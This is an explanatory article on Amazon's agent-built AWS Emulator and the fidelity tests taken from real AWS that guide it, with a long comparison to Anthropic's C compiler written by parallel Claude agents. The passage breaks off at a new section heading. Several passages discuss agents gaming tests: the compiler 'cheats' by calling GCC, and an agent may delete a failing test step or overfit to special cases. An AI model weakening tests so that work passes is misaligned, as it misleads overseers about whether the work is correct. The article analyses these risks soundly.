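# AWS Emulator: Amazon's local copy of its cloud, written by AI agents

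## What Amazon released and why developers test against a local cloud

AWS Emulator is a free program that runs on a developer's own computer and imitates Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's business of renting computing, storage and other services over the internet. Amazon released it on 11 November 2026. It covers more than 200 AWS services and needs no AWS account. Goldberg (2026), the engineer behind the idea, writes in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that AI agents produced every line of its code. Developers use such programs to test software that depends on the cloud before they run it there. They had already been doing this for about nine years with imitations of AWS made by other companies and volunteers.

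### How a program uses the cloud

A company that builds on AWS rents services it would otherwise have to run itself. S3 stores files, Lambda runs short pieces of code on demand, and Simple Queue Service (SQS) holds messages that one part of an application leaves for another. The company's software uses each service over the internet. It sends a request to an endpoint, which AWS defines as the web address of a service's entry point, and gets back a result or an error. A service's API (application programming interface) is the set of requests a program can send it and the replies and errors it can return. Each kind of request, such as creating a queue or reading a message, is called an operation. Developers usually send requests through AWS's command-line tool or its software development kits, which are libraries for different programming languages, instead of writing them by hand.

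A developer who changes code that reads from a queue can test it by creating a real queue on AWS, running the code and deleting the queue. But AWS charges for much of what such tests use, and each test has to set up its resources over the network and wait for them. The code also needs credentials, secret keys that give access to the company's account, so a faulty test can delete something important, and someone with a leaked key can do more damage. AWSInsider (2017) quoted a developer on the forum Hacker News who found it "cumbersome" to deploy software just to test it and thought that paying for every test discouraged people from testing in small steps.

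### Canned answers and working copies

The simplest way around the problem is a mock, also called a stub. The test intercepts the request before it leaves the program and returns a response the developer wrote in advance. AWS includes this feature in its Ruby development kit and recommends it for unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time and often need only a canned response.

A mock is not enough when the outcome depends on what happened before. When a program reads a message from SQS, the service hides that message from other readers for a set period, called the visibility timeout, and shows it again if the first reader has not deleted it by then. A mock with one message in it returns that message on every call, even if another reader has just received it. An application that deletes messages too slowly can therefore pass a test against this mock but ship the same order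 twice to a real customer.

An emulator is a program that answers the same requests as another system and imitates its behaviour. It keeps track of what the test has done so far, so after the test reads a message from a queue, the queue comes back empty until the timeout, when the message reappears. The application stays the same. The user only replaces the service's public address with one on the local machine, as LocalStack, a company that sells an AWS emulator, explains in its introduction for developers.

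Emulators also contain shortcuts. MiniStack, a free emulator, accepts requests to send email but only stores the messages in memory, and its backup jobs finish as soon as they start. A developer who tests against any emulator relies on it to match AWS in the behavior that matters to the application. If that behavior differs, the test gives a wrong result that looks correct.

### LocalStack and the free alternatives

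For a long time, AWS offered local versions of only a few services. One was DynamoDB Local, a copy of one of its databases, which AWS also used in a broader tool for testing application interfaces offline. LocalStack aimed to cover a wider range of services. According to AWSInsider, the project first appeared on the code-hosting site Bitbucket in August 2016 and drew attention when it reached the larger GitHub in March 2017. In *AWS Emulator is here. Here’s what LocalStack users need to know*, a post on LocalStack's blog, Neagle (2026) recalls that people in the early days usually asked why anyone would want to emulate the cloud locally. In September 2025, AWS built LocalStack into its toolkit for VS Code, a popular code editor, so that developers could test Lambda functions against it without leaving the editor (AWS, 2025).

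LocalStack came in two editions at that point. The Community edition was free and open source, but included only some of the more than 100 services in the paid Pro edition. The company then announced that it would merge the two into a single image (a packaged copy of the program, ready to download and start). From March 2026, running it would require an account and an authentication token (a string of characters that identifies the user). LocalStack later amended the free plan to allow only non-commercial use. It told users to switch before 23 March. The old Community code stayed on GitHub, and users could stay on an old version, but it would get no more security fixes.

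The founders, Waldemar Hummer and Gerta Sheganaku, gave two reasons: accurate emulation of AWS had become much more work as the scope and security requirements grew, and the company learned little from people who downloaded the free image because most were anonymous. The decision upset many developers. InfoQ's *LocalStack for AWS Drops Community Edition Raising Developer Concerns* (2026) put the cheapest paid plan at $39 per licence per month, billed annually, and quoted a Reddit user who objected that the company owed its whole reputation to being open source. In February, another user in the same thread suggested that people build a replacement themselves, since AI agents had made that affordable. Amazon released a replacement built by agents nine months later.

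Other open-source emulators came sooner. Floci, MiniStack and fakecloud run without an account or a token and are marketed to developers as a way to avoid LocalStack's new terms. Floci and MiniStack use the permissive MIT licence. Floci lists 135 AWS services, fakecloud 105, and MiniStack more than 40.

These counts come from the emulators' makers and are hard to rely on. An emulator can list a service while supporting only some of its operations, so a developer who needs a particular operation learns little from the counts. Makers also publish different counts for the same emulator. Fakecloud's home page gives 7,508 operations in one place and 3,932 in another. Floci's front page gives 135 services, while its page comparing Floci with LocalStack gives 47.

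*Amazon's open-source AWS Emulator lets developers validate their code locally* (Wheatley, 2026) presents Amazon's case for making its own emulator, which is that third-party emulators cover only a small fraction of the AWS catalogue and soon become outdated. But Floci and fakecloud cover half of the catalogue or more, at least nominally, if their makers' counts are roughly right. The complaint about becoming outdated is more persuasive, because AWS keeps changing its services and an outside team has to notice and copy each change.

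### Why coding agents raised the demand

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person directing each one. Examples include Amazon's Kiro and Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent changes the code, runs a test, reads the error and tries again, so any delay or charge for a test recurs with every attempt. An agent can also make many more attempts in a day than a person would. Credentials are a larger worry too, because an agent that holds real keys can damage real systems with one wrong command. Floci's makers lead with this point and advertise a cloud that agents "can't break". They write that the worst an agent can do there is reset a program on the developer's machine.

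Use of AI agents has spread quickly. Stack Overflow (2026), which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 59% of respondents used them at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey. The question covered all kinds of work, so the figures are only a rough guide to the use of coding agents.

Figures on how this affects testing come mainly from a LocalStack report based on a survey of software teams. *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarised the report in October. Of the respondents, 65% said their teams produced at least twice as much code as before they adopted AI, and 32% said at least five times as much. More than half (54%) encountered more bugs in AI-generated code, and 79% said their teams let AI agents use the cloud for development, testing or staging. Staging uses a rehearsal copy of the finished system that runs on the real cloud,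 and a whole team often has to share it. In staging, 42% of respondents waited more than ten minutes for each code update to take effect. At that pace, an agent that needs twenty attempts to get something right spends over three hours waiting.

LocalStack sells a product that addresses the problem its survey describes, and Pogorelec's summary doesn't say how many people responded or how the company found them. The percentages may be more accurate for LocalStack's customers than for programmers in general.

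Almost all survey respondents (97%) reported failures in production that staging could not reliably catch, such as network faults, resource limits, and faulty policies in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS service that controls who may do what. An emulator on a laptop would miss most of these faults too, because it is further from production than staging, which at least runs on AWS. The survey is therefore fair evidence that local testing saves time, but much weaker evidence that it would catch what staging misses.

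*AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code* (Sivasubramanian, 2026) describes a service from about twenty years ago named Alf, which stopped Amazon's servers from acting on the same thing at once. Faults in such a service may appear only when events happen in one particular order, which is hard to reproduce on real machines. The team therefore simulated the servers and the network inside a single program, where it could drop data or rearrange events. This removed most of the faults of that type before Alf ran on real servers, though later tests in the real environment turned up different ones. Sivasubramanian, now the AWS vice president responsible for AI agents, writes that a small team could build one such copy by hand, but that doing the same for more than 200 services would take years, and that agents meanwhile write code far faster than anyone can check it in production.

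### The release

The emulator, released on 11 November, opens an endpoint on the developer's machine, and the usual AWS tools send their requests there. EconoTimes' *AWS Launches AI-Built Emulator for Local Cloud Application Testing* (2026) gives the practical details. Linux users install the emulator as an ordinary package, while AWS points Mac and Windows users to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. The emulator is free, but the usual AWS charges apply to applications later deployed to the real cloud. Everything a test creates is held in memory and disappears when the emulator stops. If a program requests an operation that the emulator lacks, it gets the web error 501, "not implemented", which is safer than a made-up reply. AWS intends the emulator for development and testing, and warns against using it for production or security tests. By default, the emulator reports usage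 and errors to AWS, but not the contents of requests, and users can turn this reporting off.

The source code is on GitHub under CC0, a public-domain dedication by which Amazon gives up its copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone may copy, change or sell the code without crediting Amazon. The MIT licence used by Floci and MiniStack is nearly as permissive, but it requires anyone who passes the code on to keep the copyright notice. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026), AWS also publishes fidelity scores, which give the share of test scenarios that the emulator passes.

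The technology press was mostly interested in who had written the program. Cawley (2026) put that in the headline of a TechRadar article on 16 November, *A new AWS emulator has been built entirely by AI agents*. In LocalStack's reply on 13 November, Neagle congratulated AWS and mentioned that AWS engineers had invited LocalStack to take part in the announcement. Neagle also denied that the new program replaces LocalStack's, which comes with debugging tools and a browser for inspecting resources, and has sister products that imitate Microsoft's Azure cloud and the data service Snowflake. One would expect LocalStack to say this, since it now has to charge for something close to what Amazon gives away. But AWS Emulator doesn't help teams that use several clouds with any cloud except Amazon's.

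Amazon's emulator differs from earlier ones in the material its agents had to work from. AWS publishes API models, which are machine-readable descriptions of each service's operations, inputs, outputs and errors, in its own format, Smithy. EconoTimes reports that 438 of these models are behind the emulator. There are more models than services because one service can have several APIs; the email service, for instance, has an older and a newer one. An API model records that a request to read from a queue may include a visibility timeout, and that the timeout is a number, but how the queue then behaves over time mostly has to be observed. For that, the agents had the live AWS cloud as a reference implementation, a working system whose behaviour counts as correct.

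The agents' changes then had to pass gates, which are automatic checks on a code change before it joins the main version of a program. EconoTimes lists gates for whether the code builds, is secure and behaves as AWS does. Amazon relied heavily on these gates because, according to Goldberg, no one on the team wrote or reviewed any of the code.

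## The weekend prototype and the experiment that inspired it

The idea for the emulator came from an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where a researcher had a team of AI agents write a C compiler in early 2026. Goldberg calls this a "lightbulb moment." He hypothesized from it that agents with a well-defined specification and a reference implementation can faithfully implement the specification on their own. AWS had a specification in its API models and a reference implementation in its live cloud.

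The specification describes what an agent should build. The agent can check its work without asking anyone by sending the same request to the reference implementation and to its copy, comparing the replies, and changing the copy until they match.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler translates the code programmers write into the machine code a processor runs. Much basic software is written in C, including the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Lattner (2026), who built Clang, one of the main C compilers, explains in *The Claude C Compiler* that compilers are a hard test for AI because most applications can tolerate bugs, but one wrong translation can silently produce faulty programs for everyone who uses the compiler.

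Carlini describes the experiment in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The task was to write a compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust and get it to compile the Linux kernel. Sixteen copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 worked at the same time, without internet access. Each had its own copy of the code and sent finished changes to a shared one. Whenever an agent ended a session, a short script started a new one with the same instructions. No agent was in charge of the others, and most took the next obvious problem. An agent claimed a task by saving a small text file named after it, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to pick a different one.

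The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. Using the model cost just under $20,000, which Carlini thought extremely expensive compared with a subscription but a fraction of what the work would have cost by hand. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

### How tests guided the agents

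Carlini wrote none of the compiler and worked mostly on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. An agent works to pass its tests, so a faulty test leads it to solve the wrong problem. Carlini gathered established compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added new tests after seeing what the agents got wrong. Near the end, the agents often broke an old feature when they added a new one, a fault programmers call a regression. Carlini responded by adding automatic checks on every change and stricter rules against breaking existing code.

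The tests also had to allow for the agents' weaknesses. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Agents also have no sense of time and would spend hours running tests instead of fixing anything, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could spot regressions. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered everything.

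This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But the Linux kernel was one giant task. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, a C compiler that programmers have been improving since 1987. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had correctly handled the files it compiled. If the kernel failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again until it narrowed down the cause. Since each agent had different files, they found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, so finding them also required testing pairs of files.

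This part of the experiment best fits Goldberg's hypothesis. The agents could check their work against GCC at any time, and no person had to find the bugs for them. But Carlini thought of using GCC this way, after the agents had got stuck. The experiment is good evidence that agents can use a reference implementation once someone has built the test around it, but weaker evidence that they can set up such a comparison themselves.

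### What the compiler could build and where it failed

According to Carlini, the finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiled several large programs, including the databases SQLite and Postgres and the video game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including one that GCC's developers use to stress-test their own compiler.

Carlini acknowledged the compiler's limits. On x86, the processor family in most PCs, Linux starts up with 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it "simply cheats" and calls GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisations switched off.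 Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

Outsiders soon tried the compiler. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that it compiled all 2,844 C files of a Linux 6.9 kernel without an error, but the linker then failed with about 40,000 errors, so the build produced no kernel. The trial may have relied on the buggy assembler that Carlini had avoided, which could explain why its result seems to contradict his. Users also found that the "Hello world" example in the compiler's instructions failed on newly installed systems because the compiler looked for two standard files in the wrong place.

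The same trial compiled SQLite, and the resulting database answered every query correctly. But it took more than two hours to run a set of queries that took ten seconds with GCC's unoptimised version. Nearly all of that time went on a single query, which ran about 158,000 times slower. harshanu.space attributes the slowdown to inefficient use of the processor's memory, but its estimates of that effect multiply to a slowdown of only about twelve times. The database was probably also doing far more work than it should have, which would be a separate bug that a test checking only the answers would miss.

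Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, compared the two compilers on eight standard benchmark programs. Performance fell by more than 70% on average with Claude's compiler, and one program crashed every time on an Arm processor.

A C compiler also has to reject code that breaks the rules of the language, and Claude's did this badly. Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) found that it handled many obscure features of C but let through basic errors, such as arithmetic on a whole record instead of a number. Shape of Code suggests that the model had learned from published code, which compiles and so contains no such errors. The tests may also have contributed, since an agent has little reason to write code that catches invalid programs if most tests check only whether valid ones compile and run.

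Lattner considered the compiler a real milestone and "a competent textbook implementation", but thought that several design choices helped it pass the tests and would not generalize to other programs. An emulator runs the same risk, because customers will send it combinations of requests that no test covers.

Lattner also points out that Claude's training data included the code of GCC and of LLVM, the project to which Clang belongs, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. The agents therefore had a specification, a reference implementation, and knowledge of how other people had solved the same problem. Goldberg's agents had less of this knowledge because Amazon does not publish the code behind services such as SQS, although they may have learned something from open-source imitations like LocalStack's old Community edition.

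Agents have improved at this task since February. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (August 2026), agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash built another C compiler in Rust. It passed 93 of 100 randomly generated test programs, and the other seven also timed out with Clang. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a collection of very long programming tasks for agents, now includes this one, with extra tests hidden from the agents while they work.

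### Three steps and a weekend

Goldberg tried the hypothesis on Kiro with the simplest prompt that came to mind and no expectation that it would work. It had three steps:

1. Write tests based on AWS's command-line tool.
2. Keep correcting the tests until they pass on the real AWS.
3. Build a version of the service, held in memory, that passes the same tests.

The second step makes the others useful. Suppose Kiro writes a test in which a message in a queue reappears ten seconds after someone reads it, when the real delay is thirty. The test fails on the real SQS, and Kiro has to correct it. By the time Kiro starts on its own version, the tests match what AWS does. If Kiro had written both the tests and the service from memory, both could have contained the same mistake, and every test would have passed.

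Working in memory, as the third step specifies, makes the job much smaller. The real SQS has to preserve messages when machines fail and serve many customers at once, while a copy for one developer needs little more than a list of messages with a timer on each. Kiro had to reproduce how SQS responds to requests, but could leave out most of the engineering that makes it a dependable cloud service.

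After 15 minutes, Kiro returned what Goldberg calls a "passable first version" of SQS. Goldberg then refined the prompt and had Kiro build the rest of AWS over the weekend. On Monday the team began testing its own software against the result.

Goldberg admits that this prototype "obviously had gaps", so "the rest of AWS" can hardly have meant every operation of every service. The best evidence of its quality is that the team chose to use it. But the team were AWS engineers in a group that makes tools for developers, so they knew how the services should behave and were likely to recognise a wrong reply. A customer might not notice one until the application failed on the real cloud.

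Turning the prototype into a product took much longer than a weekend. The C compiler was public by 8 February, so the whole project still fits into about nine months. Goldberg warns against concluding from such a prototype that AI can build anything, and writes that software fit for customers "still requires serious engineering effort". For the emulator, this effort went into guardrails that keep the agents on task. Goldberg compares them to the lines in a colouring book, because agents do better with a well-defined area to fill in. In Goldberg's view, agents go wrong through lack of competence, not deliberate disobedience. In Carlini's compiler experiment, most of the human work similarly went into tests.

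The two differ more in how they feel about the result. Carlini warns that passing tests tempt people to believe a program is finished, although it seldom is. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in large companies' products, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. Goldberg's team later released software of this kind, trusting the guardrails to catch what a reviewer would have.

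### How engineers tested Alf by hand

Amazon's engineers had built a test environment for Alf, the lock service from about twenty years ago, without any such help. A lock is one server's exclusive claim on a piece of data or a task. Alf ran on several servers, which had to agree on who held each lock even when one crashed or messages went missing. They did this with Paxos, a procedure for getting a group of servers to agree on a single value. Researchers understood Paxos well in theory, but several companies had reported that lock services based on it were hard to get right. Sivasubramanian recalls that Alf always had to be correct while handling tens of thousands of clients, some trying to renew their locks while parts of the network were cut off from each other.

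Engineers at the time tested such systems by running them at full scale or by causing failures on purpose. Both methods worked but were expensive and could not reproduce many conditions on demand. Sivasubramanian's team instead simulated its servers and network inside a Java virtual machine, a program that runs other programs. The team also wrote tools that searched the simulation for bugs and for problems that would appear as Alf grew.

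The simulation was most useful for finding concurrency bugs, which are faults that depend on the order of events. For example, a server's request to renew its lock might arrive just after Alf has given the lock to another server, and both servers might then act as if they hold it. On real machines, this could happen once in months. In the simulation, the engineers could set up that order deliberately and inspect what Alf did. They also described parts of the design in TLA+, a mathematical language for checking how a system can behave, and found many more problems that way. They still found other problems on real servers that the simulation had not exposed.

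Sivasubramanian presents AWS Emulator as a successor to this work, with agents now building the test environment that engineers once built by hand. The comparison holds only in part. Alf's engineers chose which dangers to simulate and could create failures that a real network rarely produces. Under Goldberg's prompt, Kiro keeps a test only once it passes on the real AWS, so the tests can cover only behaviour that can be triggered there on request, and a rare outage inside Amazon's data centres is hard to capture. But every test Kiro kept had passed at least once on the service it described, while the simulated network reflected how Alf's engineers believed a network would behave.

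## How tests taken from the real cloud guide the agents

Amazon calls the tests that guide its agents "fidelity tests." Sivasubramanian defines them as end-to-end customer scenarios that agents devise from AWS's public API models.

### What an API model contains

AWS has used its Smithy models since 2018 to generate its software development kits and command-line tools. The models record each operation's inputs, outputs and errors, the protocol for sending requests, and how callers prove their identity. In the first prompt, Goldberg told Kiro to base its tests on the command-line tool, while Sivasubramanian describes agents working from the models. The difference is small because AWS generates the tool from the models.

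As AWS's *Introducing Amazon Web Services API models and publicly available resources* explains, every model consists of shapes and traits. A shape is a part of the API, such as an operation or a type of data. A trait adds information to a shape, for example that a request must include a certain value. AWS publishes the models in JSON, a wordy text format for data. In Smithy's more compact notation, a shortened part of the SQS model looks like this:

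```
operation ReceiveMessage {
    input: ReceiveMessageRequest
    output: ReceiveMessageResult
    errors: [QueueDoesNotExist, OverLimit]
}

structure ReceiveMessageRequest {
    @required
    QueueUrl: String
    MaxNumberOfMessages: Integer
    VisibilityTimeout: Integer
    WaitTimeSeconds: Integer
}

structure ReceiveMessageResult {
    Messages: MessageList
}
```

ReceiveMessage reads from a queue. The caller must give the queue's address and may add three whole numbers: the maximum number of messages to return, how many seconds to hide them from other readers, and how many seconds to wait if the queue is empty. The reply may contain a list of messages. SQS can also return an error, for instance if the queue does not exist.

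A program can generate part of an emulator from this description. AWS suggests using the models to generate the skeleton of a server, which accepts correctly formed requests but does nothing with them. A skeleton of SQS could reject a request that lacks a queue address, but it could not store a message. A programmer has to add that behaviour. In an example from AWS's *Testing techniques for serverless applications*, an emulator of S3 might save an object to disk when a program calls PutObject, so that it can return the object when the program calls GetObject. The model describes the two operations separately and doesn't specify this connection.

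The models do contain some information about behaviour, because AWS attaches English descriptions to many shapes. For example, according to the description of VisibilityTimeout, received messages stay hidden for that many seconds. An agent can read this and write a reasonable queue, but the description can't be run as a test and leaves many details open.

The makers of Alchemy, a tool for creating cloud resources from code, have agents look for such details. *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (2026) describes how these agents write tests and run them on real clouds. When the data types in Alchemy's development kit do not capture how a service behaves, the agents correct the kit. The same tests then guide the building of a local emulator. Alchemy published this in August, almost three months before Amazon released its own emulator.

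### How agents make a fidelity test

Each test sets out a scenario and the reply the agent expects at every step. Following the approach of Goldberg's first prompt, the agents correct each test until it passes on real AWS, then change the emulator until the test passes there too.

A typical scenario creates a resource, writes data to it, reads the data back and deletes it, according to *AWS Emulator 讓測試更快，但不會替你證明「像 AWS」* (ryanvale, 2026), a Chinese-language guide based on Amazon's posts. The comparison covers each call's status code (which marks a web request as successful or failed), the content of the reply, and the code and wording of any error, as well as the resources and data that the scenario leaves behind. This is much stricter than checking that each request succeeded, because an emulator that accepted every request but stored nothing would pass that check and fail only when the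 test read data back.

LocalStack used real AWS as a standard before Amazon's emulator existed. LocalStack's *Implementation details for API events* lists the tests for one service and marks some of them "AWS validated" and "Snapshot Tested", while others have neither label. A snapshot is a saved reply from AWS that later test runs compare with LocalStack's reply. Amazon's procedure requires agents to check every fidelity test on real AWS.

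### The visibility timeout as an example

Sivasubramanian gives the SQS visibility timeout as an example of something a fidelity test might check. In the illustration below, the message, the times and the agent's mistakes are invented, but the replies in the table match how SQS works.

| Step | What the test does | Reply from real SQS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates a queue with a visibility timeout of 5 seconds | The queue's address |
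| 2 | Sends the message "order 17" | An identifier for the message |
| 3 | Reads from the queue as reader A | "order 17" and a receipt handle, a code needed to delete it |
| 4 | Reads immediately as reader B | Success, with no message |
| 5 | Waits 6 seconds | None |
| 6 | Reads again as reader B | "order 17" with the same identifier and a new receipt handle |
| 7 | Deletes the message and the queue | Success |

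Suppose the agent's first version of the test expects an empty list of messages at step 4. This is a sensible guess because the model defines a list called Messages in the reply. But SQS leaves the list out when it has no message to return. The model allows both replies because it does not mark the list as required. The test therefore fails on real AWS, even though SQS has hidden the message correctly, and the agent changes the test to expect a reply without a list.

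The correction matters to customers because an application that counts the entries in the list without checking that the list exists can crash when the queue is empty. If the emulator always returned an empty list, that application would work on the developer's machine but crash on AWS.

The agent now runs the corrected test on the emulator. Suppose the emulator marks a message as hidden when someone reads it, but never removes the mark. Step 4 passes, but step 6 fails because "order 17" never comes back. The agent replaces the mark with the time the message should reappear, and the emulator compares that time with the clock on every read. If the emulator then returns the old receipt handle instead of a new one, step 6 fails again and the agent has another fault to fix.

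### A source of answers the agents did not write

A test needs a source of correct answers, which programmers call an oracle. Finding one is often harder than writing the test, because someone has to know what the program should do. The emulator's tests use AWS itself as the oracle, and this keeps an agent from building the same mistake into both the test and the emulator.

People who write their own stand-ins for a service run the same risk. Antithesis' *Better together* (2026), a post by a company that sells software for testing complex systems, points out that such a stand-in tests the programmer's own assumptions. When a test fails on an emulator from another company, the fault could be in the application or in the emulator. A fidelity test helps to show which it is for the behaviour it covers, because the expected reply came from AWS.

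The oracle also settles conflicts between the documentation and the service. If AWS returns a different error from the one in its manual, the emulator should return the error AWS returns. It should also reproduce bugs in AWS, because a customer's application will encounter them on the real cloud.

Fakecloud, one of the free alternatives to LocalStack, relies heavily on a different oracle, the Smithy models. Its makers advertise that it passes all 248,557 test variants generated from them. Such tests can check that the emulator accepts each type of request and replies in the right form. They are a poor check on the visibility timeout, because a reply with "order 17" and one without it both fit the model.

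Fakecloud's makers have added other tests, including some by the developers of Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from a written description. According to a copy of fakecloud's instructions on Project Awesome, a directory of open-source software, these tests catch faults that tests using only AWS's development kits miss. The faults include missing fields in replies, as in the SQS example, and errors that appear when a program waits for a resource to be ready.

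A perfect score against the models can therefore mean less than a much lower score against real AWS. *AWS Emulator, hands-on* (patricet, 2026) reports that Amazon's emulator passed 69.4% of its own fidelity tests five days after its release. That does not make it less accurate than fakecloud, because the two scores measure different things.

### Behaviour that the tests miss

Amazon documents how agents make the tests. The weaknesses of the method are largely a matter of inference from how such tests work.

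Running a test on real AWS can show that one of its expectations is wrong, but not that one is missing. In the SQS example, the agent could also have got past the failure at step 4 by deleting the step. The shorter test would pass on AWS, but it would also pass on an emulator that never hid messages. An agent told to make a test pass has some incentive to do this, so someone or something also has to check that the tests remain demanding.

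An emulator can behave wrongly in many ways and still pass even the full test. Reader B looks once immediately and once after six seconds, so an emulator that brought the message back after one second would pass. An emulator that hid every message for five seconds, whatever timeout the customer had chosen, would also pass. Another read after four seconds would catch the first fault, and a second test with a different timeout would catch the other.

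Even without cheating, an agent that fixes one failing test at a time can end up with a collection of special cases instead of the general rule that AWS follows. Lattner saw this risk in Claude's C compiler. Developers can check for it by keeping some tests hidden from the agents, or by changing the values in a test after the emulator has passed it.

No set of tests can cover every case. A request to read from a queue may ask for one to ten messages, set a visibility timeout of up to 12 hours and wait up to 20 seconds. In whole seconds, that allows more than nine million combinations for a single operation, before counting the queue's possible states. Most of these combinations follow the same few rules, so a modest number of well-chosen tests can cover much of the behavior, but the agents have to guess where the rules change.

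Agents can easily miss how the real cloud handles invalid requests. An agent that devises customer scenarios will tend to write requests that work, and the API model lists the possible errors but often does not define exactly when each one occurs. *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* compared earlier emulators with five real services from AWS and Microsoft's Azure, and found that 94 of 255 operations (37%) behaved differently. For example, an emulator of Azure's storage accepted a request with a badly formed web address, which the real service rejected. An application that sent such requests would pass its local tests and fail after release. The study predates Amazon's emulator, so the 37% figure does not apply to it, but any fidelity test that uses only valid addresses would miss the same kind of mistake.

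Permissions cause a similar problem. AWS's *Challenges when testing serverless applications* warns that a call to an emulator often uses a placeholder identity with broader permissions than the application will have on the real cloud. The test may show what a Lambda function does after it creates a storage bucket, but not whether AWS would let it create one. A fidelity test that an agent runs with an administrator's permissions wouldn't show this either, since AWS would never refuse its requests for lack of permission.

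Antithesis nevertheless tells customers that they can test their software "knowing every interaction plays out exactly as it will in production". Fidelity tests cannot support such a strong claim. In the same post, Antithesis acknowledges that the emulator does not yet fully imitate all of AWS's services.

### Timing and chance

SQS's standard queues spread messages over several servers, and an ordinary read checks only some of them, so it can return nothing even when a message is waiting. In the example, step 6 could fail on real AWS even though the message had reappeared and the test was right.

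A correct test can fail by chance, so an agent that corrects its test after every failure could replace a true expectation with a false one. If a correct test fails by chance in one run out of ten, it has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. The agent should repeat a failed test before changing it. For SQS, it should also use the setting that makes the service wait for a message, because SQS then checks all its servers.

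Rare behaviour causes the opposite problem, because the tests may never record it. A standard queue occasionally delivers the same message twice. If this happened once in 10,000 reads (an invented rate), 100 runs of a test with one read would have about a 1% chance of producing a duplicate. The agents would probably build a queue that always delivers each message once. Developers testing on this emulator would then miss a bug that charges a customer again when a message arrives twice.

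A test can also miss a difference in speed. Creating a database on AWS takes minutes, so a test has to keep checking whether the database is ready. An emulator that makes the database available immediately passes the same test. This saves developers time, but an application that doesn't wait for the database will work locally and then fail on AWS. The emulator would have to imitate the delay, or at least report the database as not ready for a while, to expose that fault.

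Some behaviour is slow to observe. To confirm the longest SQS visibility timeout, an agent would need to wait 12 hours for the message to reappear. It will probably test a timeout of a few seconds and assume that longer ones work the same way, which is reasonable for SQS but might not be for a service that treats long periods differently.

### Costly and irreversible operations

Every fidelity test has to pass on real AWS at least once, so it has real consequences. A guide that comes with Strands Agents, AWS's toolkit for building AI agents, explains that live services limit how many requests a program may send and are sometimes unavailable, and that a test on them may send real emails or change a database that people are using. Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving the agents separate accounts with nothing valuable in them.

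Some services are expensive to test even in a separate account. LocalStack warns that an agent experimenting with managed databases or large groups of servers can run up a painful bill, whereas storage buckets and short Lambda functions cost little. LocalStack has an interest in making the real cloud sound expensive, but the price difference is real. Amazon can pay for such tests more easily than other emulator makers because it owns the cloud, but it still has reason to test a small database more often than a large one.

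Other operations are hard to undo, such as registering an internet domain, closing an account, or buying computing capacity for up to three years. When a customer asks AWS to delete an encryption key, it waits at least seven days. Agents can safely test some of the errors these operations return, such as the reply to a request with a missing value. Successful requests are harder to test repeatedly, so an emulator may have to rely more on the API model and its English descriptions to reproduce them.

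Limits can be awkward to test as well. The OverLimit error in the SQS model occurs when a queue has too many messages that readers have received but not deleted. The limit for a standard queue is about 120,000. Even in batches of ten, a test would need about 12,000 requests to send that many messages and at least 12,000 more to read them. An agent could do this, but testing this one rare error would take far longer than the visibility test.

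### Changes in AWS

A fidelity test describes how AWS behaved when the agent last ran it there. The makers of Substrate, another AWS emulator, say that mocks "silently diverge" from the service when AWS adds fields to a reply, changes error codes or splits long results into pages differently. A recorded test has the same weakness if no one runs it on AWS again. When AWS changes, the emulator keeps passing a test that requires the old behaviour.

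AWS has strong reasons not to change existing behaviour. *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services (Operational Systems)*, by Jaber, Jin and colleagues, describes this constraint on S3, which is 20 years old and handles an average of more than 200 million requests a second. S3's API has to keep evolving, and AWS has sometimes completely reimplemented the service for a new type of storage, but every change has to remain compatible with what customers already use. Most old tests should therefore stay valid for a long time, and an emulator probably falls behind more often because AWS adds features than because it changes existing ones.

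Jaber and colleagues check such changes with reference models, which describe how S3 should behave. Engineers test the real service against these models. The emulator's agents instead treat the real service as correct. A reference model could give the agents general rules that they otherwise have to infer from individual tests, but the specification Sivasubramanian describes consists of the public API models.

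Amazon can detect many changes to AWS by comparing new versions of the API models with old ones, which reveals new operations and fields, and by running the fidelity tests on AWS again, which reveals changes in the behaviour they cover. Both checks would miss a change that leaves the model as it was and affects only untested behaviour. Such a change would probably go unnoticed until a customer's application worked on the emulator but failed on AWS.

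## How the agents divide, check and merge the work

In the weekend prototype, Kiro wrote both the tests and the services that had to pass them. Amazon has since divided this work among three groups of agents, according to Radar Digital's *AWS Emulator* (2026), which summarizes Goldberg's post. The first group writes fidelity tests and checks them on real AWS. The second runs those tests on the emulator and looks for differences, and the third changes the emulator's code to remove them. Each change must then pass the gates.

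### Three groups of agents

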